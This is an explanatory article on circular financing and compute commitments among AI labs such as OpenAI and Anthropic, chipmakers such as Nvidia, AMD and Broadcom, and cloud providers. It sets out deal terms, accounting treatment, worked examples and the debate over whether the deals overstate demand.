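# Circular financing and compute commitments between AI labs, chipmakers and cloud providers

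## How the deals work: OpenAI and its suppliers

In circular financing, a seller provides money or credit to a customer that buys the seller's products, directly or through another company. The sellers here are chipmakers, mainly Nvidia and AMD, and cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which rent out computing power from their data centres. The customers are AI labs, the companies that build large AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have made the largest deals. Since 2025, both have announced compute commitments (stated or contracted future spending on chips, cloud capacity or data-centre leases) worth many times their yearly revenue.

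Circular financing is a form of vendor financing, an older and broader practice in which a seller helps a customer pay through a loan, investment or guarantee. It is uncontroversial for a tractor maker to lend a farmer the price of a tractor, because the farmer repays the loan from the harvest. In the AI deals, the seller usually takes a stake in the customer as well, and the sums are large enough to show up in the seller's own sales. Investors and forecasters treat those sales as evidence of what customers will pay for. Most of the dispute over circular financing is about how much the sellers' own money distorts that evidence.

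### The path of the money

OpenAI rents most of its computing power under contracts with cloud providers. Some of these are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. The provider builds or leases a data centre, fills it with chips, and bills OpenAI for their use. Money therefore flows from ChatGPT's users to OpenAI, then to the cloud provider, and then to the chipmaker.

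Users do not yet pay OpenAI enough to cover its spending on computing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relayed figures from a company presentation in which OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and compute and infrastructure spending averaging more than four times that amount a year through 2030. Investors and lenders have to cover the gap, and some of them also sell OpenAI its computing, so the money they put in can return to them as revenue.

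Nvidia's investment in OpenAI often returns to Nvidia through a third company. *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) describes deals in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI buys from a cloud provider in which Nvidia also holds shares, and the provider buys or leases Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's backing also lowers its partners' borrowing costs. Kahn reported that startups building data centres have often had to borrow at rates as high as 15%, against 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that with Nvidia as a shareholder, OpenAI and CoreWeave could borrow at close to the lower rates. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared this to parents co-signing a mortgage.

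Headlines about these deals tend to give a single dollar figure, which may be the maximum in a letter of intent (a statement of planned terms that does not oblige either side to complete the deal), the value of a signed contract, a spending forecast, or cash already paid. Many deals are also measured in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power that the industry uses for data-centre capacity.

### Equity: Nvidia's letter and Nvidia's stake

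In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt came into use, which works out at $10 billion per gigawatt. The plan was circular because OpenAI would receive Nvidia's money as it installed Nvidia's chips.

The letter never became a contract on those terms. Nvidia warned in November 2025 that the two companies might not reach a final agreement (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Says There's No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed With the $100 Billion*). On December 2, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026, The American Bazaar was describing the plan as stalled.

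The deal that followed was smaller and more conventional. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on February 27, announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money: $30 billion from Nvidia, $30 billion from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. Nvidia's investment equals about 3.6% of the company's value including the new money. The same announcement covered 3 gigawatts of dedicated capacity for inference (running finished models) and 2 gigawatts for training, all on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's investment was still paired with purchases of its systems, but OpenAI announced no schedule that releases Nvidia's money gigawatt by gigawatt.

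It is harder to tell how much of the $30 billion Nvidia had paid by spring. In its report for the quarter ended April 26, 2026, Nvidia recorded net additions of $17.9 billion across all its holdings in private companies, and a further $27 billion in investment commitments, subject to contingencies. It almost certainly had not recorded the full OpenAI stake by that date. In August 2026, Nvidia also provided guarantees for OpenAI that, according to Jon Peddie Research, help secure about 4.25 gigawatts at a campus in Ohio.

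### Warrants: AMD's shares for OpenAI's orders

Unlike Nvidia, its larger rival, AMD offered OpenAI shares in itself rather than buying shares in OpenAI. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI intends to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting with the MI450 series. In return, AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them.

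OpenAI has to earn the shares. In its quarterly report for the period to June 27, 2026, AMD set out the conditions:

- The shares vest in tranches as purchases of AMD chips reach set milestones. Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates count, and so do indirect ones through authorised third parties, so a cloud provider that buys AMD chips on OpenAI's behalf can move OpenAI towards its shares.
- AMD's own share price must reach specified targets.
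- Each vested tranche then has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before OpenAI can exercise it.
- The right expires on October 5, 2030.

The first tranche vests with the first gigawatt, and the last ones vest as purchases approach six gigawatts, according to the announcement text in WWT's *AMD and OpenAI Announce Strategic Partnership to Deploy 6 Gigawatts*. The final tranche also requires an AMD share price of $600. AMD closed at $453.46 on November 23, 2026, according to *AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026). At that price, 160 million shares, nearly 10% of the AMD shares outstanding that month, are worth about $72.6 billion.

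OpenAI has received none of the shares so far. None had vested by September 26, 2026, and AMD did not expect any to become exercisable within 60 days of November 18. AMD did register the shares for resale on November 23, so once OpenAI holds them, it can sell them on the market and spend the cash on chips or anything else. AMD would receive nothing from such a sale. Its existing shareholders would bear the cost, since each would own a smaller part of the company.

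Under the general US revenue standard, a seller that gives a customer something of value must normally deduct it from the price of the goods, unless the customer provides a separate product or service in exchange. If AMD sold chips for $100 and gave the customer $20 of shares as part of the deal, it would report revenue of $80. The warrant should therefore lower AMD's reported revenue as OpenAI's purchases build up. At the end of June 2026, AMD stated that the warrants had had no effect on its results.

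AMD classifies the warrants it gave OpenAI and, in February 2026, Meta as a liability until they meet certain conditions. The warrants let the two companies buy AMD shares for a penny each, so the liability grows when AMD's share price rises. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD booked a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share, for the two matching warrants. *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (International Business Times, 2026) describes the charge as a revaluation and says it was the first time the two agreements had affected AMD's reported earnings. The charge is separate from any deduction from revenue.

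### Long cloud contracts

The largest sums are in contracts for cloud capacity. OpenAI agrees to buy computing for several years, and the provider uses the promise of that income to raise money and build. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. As soon as it signs, the provider can add the contract to its backlog, the total value of contracted sales it has not yet delivered.

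OpenAI's largest deal is with Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had signed a contract to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, starting in 2027. No Oracle investment in OpenAI was reported alongside it, so the contract on its own is an ordinary sale. It is indirectly part of the circular financing because Oracle fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is now an OpenAI shareholder.

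The loops are tighter with CoreWeave. OpenAI signed three contracts with it during 2025, worth up to about $22.4 billion in total. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips and owned about 7% of the company at the end of June 2025. Nvidia also agreed to spend $1.3 billion over four years on CoreWeave's cloud and, in a further deal worth $6.3 billion, to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. If OpenAI or another customer fell away, Nvidia would therefore pay for some of the idle chips it had sold. Kahn estimated that CoreWeave had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips (250,000 of them at around $30,000 each) and concluded that essentially all of Nvidia's investment had come back to it as revenue. The comparison is loose, because the $3 billion he gives for Nvidia's stake was its market value in September 2025, and Nvidia may have paid less for it. But he is right that far more money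 had gone from CoreWeave to Nvidia than the other way.

Microsoft was OpenAI's first large backer and remains a major shareholder. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27%, and OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Most of Microsoft's investment came years before that contract, in a lab that already ran on Microsoft's cloud, so it would be a stretch to say Microsoft paid for the $250 billion order. But the value of its stake and its cloud sales to OpenAI both depend on how well OpenAI does.

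OpenAI's contract with Amazon became circular within about three months. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud division that included no investment from Amazon. Three months later the two companies added $100 billion of orders over eight years, according to Briefly's *OpenAI gets $110 billion in funding from a trio of tech powerhouses*, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Of that, $15 billion was due at the start and the other $35 billion was to follow later. The American Bazaar cited an earlier report by The Information that the later investment could depend on OpenAI either achieving artificial general intelligence or going public by the end of the year.

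Some of this capacity is already in use. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was running Nvidia's two previous generations of chips at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

### One gigawatt, worked through

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, made up of $28 billion for installed computing equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for extra power supply. These figures are five times the estimated costs of a 200-megawatt campus, which total $8.2 billion.

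Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares as that gigawatt is built, the rate in the 2025 letter. That equals about 24% of the cost of the campus, or 36% of the cost of the equipment. The other $31 billion has to come from the cloud provider's cash flow and lenders, and from OpenAI's other investors and paying users.

Nvidia would receive only part of the $28 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's smaller campus holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at $4 million each, which scales up to about $23 billion per gigawatt. Kahn cited a higher estimate from New Street Research, that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring back $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. Depending on the estimate, Nvidia's investment equals between 29% and 43% of what customers spend on its systems, so others pay for more than half.

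Now the books. Take the simplest version, in which a cloud provider buys the equipment and rents it to OpenAI.

| | When Nvidia invests | When the chips arrive | While the campus runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Swaps $10 billion of cash for $10 billion of shares; no revenue, no expense | Records the sale as revenue | Records gains or losses on the shares, outside revenue |
| Cloud provider | Nothing | Records the equipment as an asset | Records OpenAI's payments as revenue and writes the equipment down year by year |
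| OpenAI | Receives $10 billion of cash against new shares; no revenue | Nothing | Records its payments to the provider as an expense |

Nothing in this sequence requires Nvidia to deduct the $10 billion from its sales, provided it pays a fair price for the shares. It records the stake at cost and adjusts the value when a new funding round sets a different price or when the stake loses value. In the quarter to April 26, 2026, Nvidia recorded $2.6 billion of paper gains from such adjustments to its stakes in private companies, as other income.

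Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the chips, while the other two companies record the cost of those chips gradually. If the provider depreciated $28 billion of equipment evenly over five years, it would show an expense of $5.6 billion a year. A construction boom will therefore raise Nvidia's profits well before anyone knows whether the campus can cover its costs. When the 2025 letter appeared, Kahn expected Nvidia to lease chips to OpenAI. Under a lease, Nvidia would bear the depreciation and could end up with chips that nobody wanted.

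The same calculation can be applied to AMD's warrant. Spread over 6 gigawatts, $72.6 billion of shares comes to about $12 billion per gigawatt, or 43% of Van Nieuwerburgh's equipment cost. This is a rough measure, because he priced Nvidia's racks and the last tranche requires a higher share price than AMD had in November 2026. If every tranche vested, AMD would have given OpenAI more per gigawatt than Nvidia proposed to invest, and unlike Nvidia, it would hold no OpenAI shares in return.

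### OpenAI's total

These deals overlap, so adding them all together would count some of the same hardware twice. An Nvidia chip in an Oracle data centre, for example, counts towards both the gigawatts in Nvidia's deal and the $300 billion in Oracle's. The four cloud contracts above can be added together, and they total about $710 billion after Amazon's expansion, but they cover different years and some run well past 2030.

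OpenAI's own totals have changed several times. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave the first in November 2025. Stan reported the second and fourth, and Hess (2026) reported the third in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments, in Altman's words | Eight | $175 billion |
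| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for compute spending | To 2030 | $120 billion, if from 2026 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Projected compute spending | To 2030 | $150 billion, if from 2026 |
| September 2026, from a July presentation | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

OpenAI's move from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may have been a moderation, as the company presented it, but the two figures are also compatible with a single unchanged plan. The second figure covers about three fewer years, and because OpenAI's spending is rising, the missing years would be the most expensive. If spending grew by the same dollar amount each year from 2026 and totaled $1.4 trillion over eight years, the first five years would account for $583 billion.

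The rise from $600 billion to $750 billion is better supported, since both figures describe compute spending up to 2030 and Hess reported the second as an increase on the first. The further rise to $856 billion is doubtful. That figure became public in September, but it comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July, the same month the $750 billion figure appeared, and it includes infrastructure. Stan warned that part of the gap between February's $600 billion and the $856 billion could reflect different definitions, and the same could be true of the $106 billion gap between the two July figures.

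All the later totals are forecasts, and OpenAI does not expect to fund them mainly from new investment. In its July presentation, OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in its May projection. Investors and lenders would have to supply that amount. At least $578 billion of the $856 billion in spending must therefore come from OpenAI's customers or remain on the balance sheets of partners that build first and are paid later. OpenAI assumed revenue of $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the figure for 2026.

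## Anthropic's deals with cloud providers and chipmakers

Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, but outsiders can check the terms more closely than OpenAI's. To go public in November 2026, Anthropic had to file a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The first public version appeared on October 26, and some figures rose with each amendment. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) uses the first version to trace payments in both directions. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the minimum payments from the November 2 amendment.

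| Supplier | Money into Anthropic | Anthropic's spending | Period of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion under agreements from 2023 and 2024; $5 billion paid under an April 2026 agreement; up to $15 billion more, conditional | At least $110.0 billion, contracted | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | $10 billion paid under a March 2026 agreement, on top of earlier investments; up to $20 billion more, conditional | At least $121.3 billion, contracted | April 2026 to July 2033 |
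| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion, contracted | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025 | Indirect, through cloud providers | — |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of loans, agreed March 2026 | $125.2 billion lease, contracted | Five years |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion, committed by September 2026 | More than $20 billion, expected | — |

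The contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are take-or-pay. Anthropic can end them only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also end the Microsoft contract on one other ground.

### Amazon

Under an April 2026 deal summarised by inter.capital, Amazon would put a new $5 billion into Anthropic at once and up to $20 billion as Anthropic met milestones. Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and get up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

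The filing shows a firm order of at least $110.0 billion, but lists $15 billion in conditional money, $5 billion less than the earlier figure. Amazon releases this money $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so it may have already paid one instalment, or the terms may have changed. Of the deals still in place, this one most closely resembles the 2025 plan under which Nvidia would have paid OpenAI in stages, gigawatt by gigawatt. Even if Amazon pays every instalment, the $20 billion in the filing covers only 18% of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

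Part of Amazon's earlier investment in Anthropic is still a loan. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free notes that were supposed to convert into shares, but converting them would have taken it above its 12% ownership cap. Amazon also buys Anthropic's models, and when the notes fall due, it can recover the debt by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

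### Google and Broadcom

Google supplies its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it develops with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic's minimum spending with Google rose during 2026 from $111.1 billion in the confidential draft described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) to about $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Anthropic estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion on top of this minimum for TPU capacity from Google and other providers, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031.

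Anthropic can draw a further $20 billion from Google until December 2030, and had drawn none of it by June 30, 2026. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Anthropic says it has beaten them in the past. The money would still be hardest to get if sales slowed, which is when Anthropic would most need help with its minimum payments. Other accounts give larger sums. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $30 billion of Google funding that could be tied to revenue targets, and Parameter puts the whole pledge at up to $40 billion.

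An April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom covers TPU capacity from 2027. Inter.capital put it at about 3.5 gigawatts, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at five. Broadcom's part includes the most literal vendor financing in any of these deals. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (Wang, Vinn and Cherney, 2026). It can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later and can convert into Anthropic shares. Broadcom lends no cash. Interest runs at 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of notes left for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. If Anthropic is in breach when it issues a note, the rate is 13%.

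Broadcom has also brought in outside lenders. *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), published on October 26, describes a new financing vehicle, funded by banks and Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom can collect the purchase price from the vehicle while Anthropic pays rent over several years. In return, Broadcom gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the loss if the chips prove worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee, which matches the size of the loans that rank first for repayment, leaves Broadcom with much of the risk that its chips lose value.

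Google provides similar support for data-centre buildings. In December 2025 the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease, worth about $7 billion, for 245 megawatts of capacity at its Louisiana campus. The tenant is Fluidstack, a neocloud working with Anthropic, and Google agreed to cover the rent if Fluidstack could not. Anthropic gets computing capacity from this arrangement rather than cash. Without Google's guarantee, the landlord might not have been able to finance that capacity on the credit of a young tenant.

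### Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD

On November 18, 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Some of Nvidia's investment can return to it when Microsoft buys Nvidia chips.

Anthropic's Azure commitment had grown to $44.9 billion by October 2026, and the spending period began in November. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This right could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

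AMD committed to buy Anthropic's stock and to supply the company with computing capacity. In its deal with OpenAI, by contrast, AMD gave the customer a warrant to buy AMD shares.

Most of OpenAI's circular deals use Nvidia's chips, whether the cloud provider is Oracle, Microsoft or CoreWeave. Among Anthropic's deals with its investors, only the Azure deal clearly includes Nvidia. The larger deals, with Amazon and Google, mainly use those companies' own chips, Trainium and TPUs. Each company is therefore investor, cloud provider and chip designer at once, so Anthropic's payments go directly back to the investor. Anyone who judged demand by Nvidia's sales alone would miss most of this spending, and would also need to look at Amazon's and Google's cloud revenue and Broadcom's chip sales.

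### The $895 billion

In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure, as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The total covers contracts signed by September 30, 2026 and some signed afterwards, including leases on buildings that have not opened. It is neither debt owed today nor money already spent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion.

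Half of the $895.4 billion falls due within a little over four years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) sets out the schedule:

- $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, or slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace;
- $377.7 billion from then to the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year;
- nearly all of the remaining $447.9 billion between 2031 and 2045, about $30 billion a year.

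The low average after 2030 is a poor guide to how much computing Anthropic will need by then, because Anthropic has not yet signed most contracts for those years. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments under agreements without a fixed value.

Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that they can leave at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Anthropic signed its Amazon, Google and Broadcom agreements after he said this, so he was describing a much smaller plan.

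About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments, or 24%, is in agreements that one side has a right to end or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) instead counted named contracts and found $671.5 billion, of which it classed $441.7 billion as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable.

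The 24% may be too low because of one contract. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, for capacity on Nvidia's chips. The bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would avoid at least three full months of bills, about $9 billion, before the end of September 2027. But only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in avoidable spending falls due by then, so the $213.8 billion can hardly include everything Anthropic could avoid paying SpaceXAI. Either the $895.4 billion includes only part of the SpaceXAI spending, or Anthropic could avoid paying more than a quarter of the $895.4 billion.

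SpaceXAI is also the largest supplier with no reported stake in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found several smaller suppliers of this kind. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, has a seven-year contract worth about $11.6 billion, and the neoclouds Nscale and CoreWeave also supply capacity. Without a stake in Anthropic, these deals are ordinary sales, though Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave still connects that deal to the circular financing. Akamai and Nscale would suffer far more than Amazon if Anthropic failed to pay, because Akamai's contract comes to about 39% of its yearly revenue and Nscale's to about 23 times its revenue.

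### The investors' second gain

Amazon earns money from Anthropic both by selling it computing and by owning a stake in it, and so far its stake has been worth more. Spread evenly over ten years, the $110.0 billion minimum brings AWS about $11 billion of revenue a year, from which it still has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. Amazon's accounts valued its $13 billion of investments at $238.7 billion on September 30, 2026, more than twice the whole ten-year order.

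The increase affects Amazon's profits in two ways. About $92.5 billion of the total is preferred shares. Amazon revalues these when a new funding round sets a price, as Nvidia does with its private stakes, and records the gain outside its operating profit, so these gains come in jumps. Anthropic's last funding round before September was in May and June, at the equivalent of $58.90 a share, and Amazon's adjustment for the third quarter was only $39 million.

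Amazon's next gain on its Anthropic stake should be large. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), while Amazon was carrying its preferred shares at about $56.40 each. At the offer price, Amazon's shares would be worth roughly $44 billion more. The actual gain will depend on the market price when Amazon closes its books.

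The other $146.2 billion is the old notes. Amazon estimates their value every quarter, and it rises with Anthropic's share price because Amazon has the right to convert the notes into shares. In past annual reports, Amazon has classed such notes as available for sale, which means that gains go straight to shareholders' equity and enter profit only when Amazon converts or sells the notes. Anthropic has to record the notes' rise in value as a cost, which came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although it paid no cash. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did.

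Google's gain is harder to estimate because its parent, Alphabet, attributes its investment gains largely to "a private company" that it does not name. Alphabet's holdings in private companies total about 31% of its yearly revenue, so its Anthropic stake can be worth no more than that. For both investors, a serious setback at Anthropic would reduce the value of their shares and put the cloud payments in doubt at the same time.

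## Do the deals overstate demand? The two cases

Critics of circular financing think the sellers' own money has made chip sales and backlog unreliable for forecasting what customers will pay. Defenders think the sellers are helping customers buy something scarce and useful. The dispute intensified in September 2025, when Nvidia's $100 billion letter to OpenAI added to investors' fears of a bubble, according to Fortune. It intensified again in November 2026, after Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and commentators asked how much of the company's revenue had depended on his willingness to finance customers.

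### What an order is evidence of

When a company spends its own money on chips, it presumably expects to earn more from them than they cost. If the chipmaker put up part of the money, that part shows only that the chipmaker was willing to invest. *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), from the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc, says outsiders struggle to separate end-user demand from demand the industry is funding itself, though the demand need not be "fictitious".

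Other critics go further. Quartz compared the deals to a game of Monopoly in which the same money counts as new wealth each time it passes "go". It also cited Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley, who warned that such loops can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that some apparent revenue is "really just the same stock of money going in circles".

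In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, Smith (2025) quotes Krugman but asks whether the deals are round-tripping or vendor financing. In his example of round-tripping, two start-ups secretly agree to buy advertising from each other. Both report higher revenue although neither has earned anything, and investors who look only at sales give them money. Smith adds that something similar can happen legally and by accident.

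The AI deals are closer to vendor financing. The companies announce them publicly, and the chips exist and run models that people use. When presenting a round of alliances, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other." The charge of fraud is therefore weak, but the critics' main point is that a fully disclosed order for real chips can still be larger than the buyer could have afforded without the seller's help.

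### One order, three announcements

Suppose a lab owes a cloud provider $100 for computing. The provider buys $60 of chips to provide it, and the chipmaker invests $20 in the lab. The three announced deals add up to $180, though the lab needs only $80 from other sources.

| | Receives from the other two | Pays to the other two | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $20 | $100 | –$80 |
| Cloud provider | $100 | $60 | +$40 |
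| Chipmaker | $60 | $20 | +$40 |

Most of the difference between $180 and $80 comes from two counting errors. The provider's price already includes the $60 of chips, so adding the chip sale counts them twice, which would be a mistake in any supply chain. Another $20 is the investment, which is not a purchase. A forecaster can avoid both errors by counting only the lab's $100 order.

The remaining $20, the part of the lab's bill that the chipmaker covers, is harder to remove because a forecaster cannot find it in the cloud provider's backlog, which lists the full $100. The $20 is a fifth of the lab's bill but a third of the chipmaker's sales, so critics and defenders can quote different shares for the same deal and both be right.

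The other $80 does not have to come from customers either. If the lab's users pay $30, other investors and lenders must supply $50, and they too are betting on future customers. The order then exceeds what users pay by $70, and the chipmaker's investment accounts for only $20 of that gap. Orders from a lab that loses money can therefore overstate demand even without circular financing. Defenders would add that builders of railways and power stations also spend before their customers pay, so such a gap does not prove that the customers will never come.

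### A minority of the cost

Defenders of the deals point out that suppliers cover only a small part of what the labs spend. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* compared the $100 billion in Nvidia's 2025 letter with roughly $500 billion of investment for the same 10 gigawatts, which makes Nvidia's share a fifth. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?*, written while the plan in that letter still stood, argues that OpenAI and CoreWeave had to buy Nvidia's equipment anyway, regardless of where the money came from. Morningstar called the deals worth watching but not alarming, because demand for AI is "both real and booming".

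The wider market also has other sources of money, at least for now. The economics institute INET considers most of the largest deals "remarkably circular", but it cites an estimate that hyperscalers' cash flow and the high-grade bond market could probably cover all of the roughly $700 billion that data centres need in 2026. By 2030, on the same estimate, the annual need exceeds $1.4 trillion, more than those sources can supply. If that is right, suppliers' money will matter more as the build-out continues.

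In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) accepts that a large company may reasonably invest in a promising start-up that is also its customer. But he argues that the share of funding the company provides directly understates its effect, because Amazon and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic also gave other investors the confidence to invest.

The indirect effect can be larger than the investment. In the example, suppose the lab borrows the whole $80, and the chipmaker's backing cuts its interest rate from 15% to 9%, about the gap Kahn reported. The lab saves $4.80 a year, or $24 over five years if it repays no principal in that time, which is more than the $20 the chipmaker invested. With a guarantee, the chipmaker may pay nothing, even though the order might not exist without the guarantee. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as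 it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) relayed press reports in July that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's data-centre project in Ohio. The figure was a possible liability rather than money paid.

Baker makes a much stronger claim in *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News* (2026). Citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, he writes that Nvidia apparently sold the bulk of its chips to companies it was subsidising in some way, and that this "hugely boosted its sales". But Nvidia can subsidise a customer without paying for all of its orders. In the example, the chipmaker put in $20, while all $60 of chip sales depend on the lab it supports. To support his claim, Baker would need to estimate how much those customers would have bought without help.

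Huang's departure may eventually provide one. Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to fall sharply under a chief executive less willing to finance customers, and he jokes that anyone who thinks Huang is essential to the AI boom must think it is a bubble. On Nvidia's next earnings call, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital" (BNN Bloomberg, *'Business as usual'*, 2026). Management also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75% on the call (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). The forecast is only weak evidence against Baker's view, because Nvidia's existing stakes and guarantees can continue to support orders while it is more careful with new money.

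### Scarce chips

During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, carriers laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that AI companies have the opposite problem, too little computing capacity. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers put Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Buyers stockpiling chips to please a supplier would have little reason to hurry.

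Scarcity also limits what a chipmaker can achieve by financing its customers. A reader commenting on Smith's post argued that Nvidia's money cannot increase the number of chips sold, because Nvidia already sells everything it can make and its manufacturer, TSMC, needs time to add capacity. If OpenAI could not pay for a chip, the reader argued, someone else would buy it.

This argument supports using chip counts as a signal of demand, but does little to support using revenue. As the same reader noted, if supply is fixed and Nvidia gives one bidder more to spend, prices rise. Nvidia then reports higher sales for the same number of chips, and every other buyer pays more too. The argument also no longer holds once TSMC's capacity catches up with demand.

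Heavy use of OpenAI's chips is good evidence that people want the service at today's prices, but weaker evidence that they would pay what it costs to run, because customers' payments do not yet cover OpenAI's computing bill.

### Investors who are also sellers

Investors usually want a start-up to keep its costs down. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that when the investor also sells the start-up its computing, "that discipline disappears entirely". In his account, a hyperscaler buys shares in an AI lab at a price it sets and gets the money back as cloud revenue. The lab's high spending then helps justify a higher valuation, which later investors take as their starting point. He cites Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which cost $8 billion and was valued at $60.6 billion in Amazon's accounts by February 2026, partly based on Amazon's own estimates.

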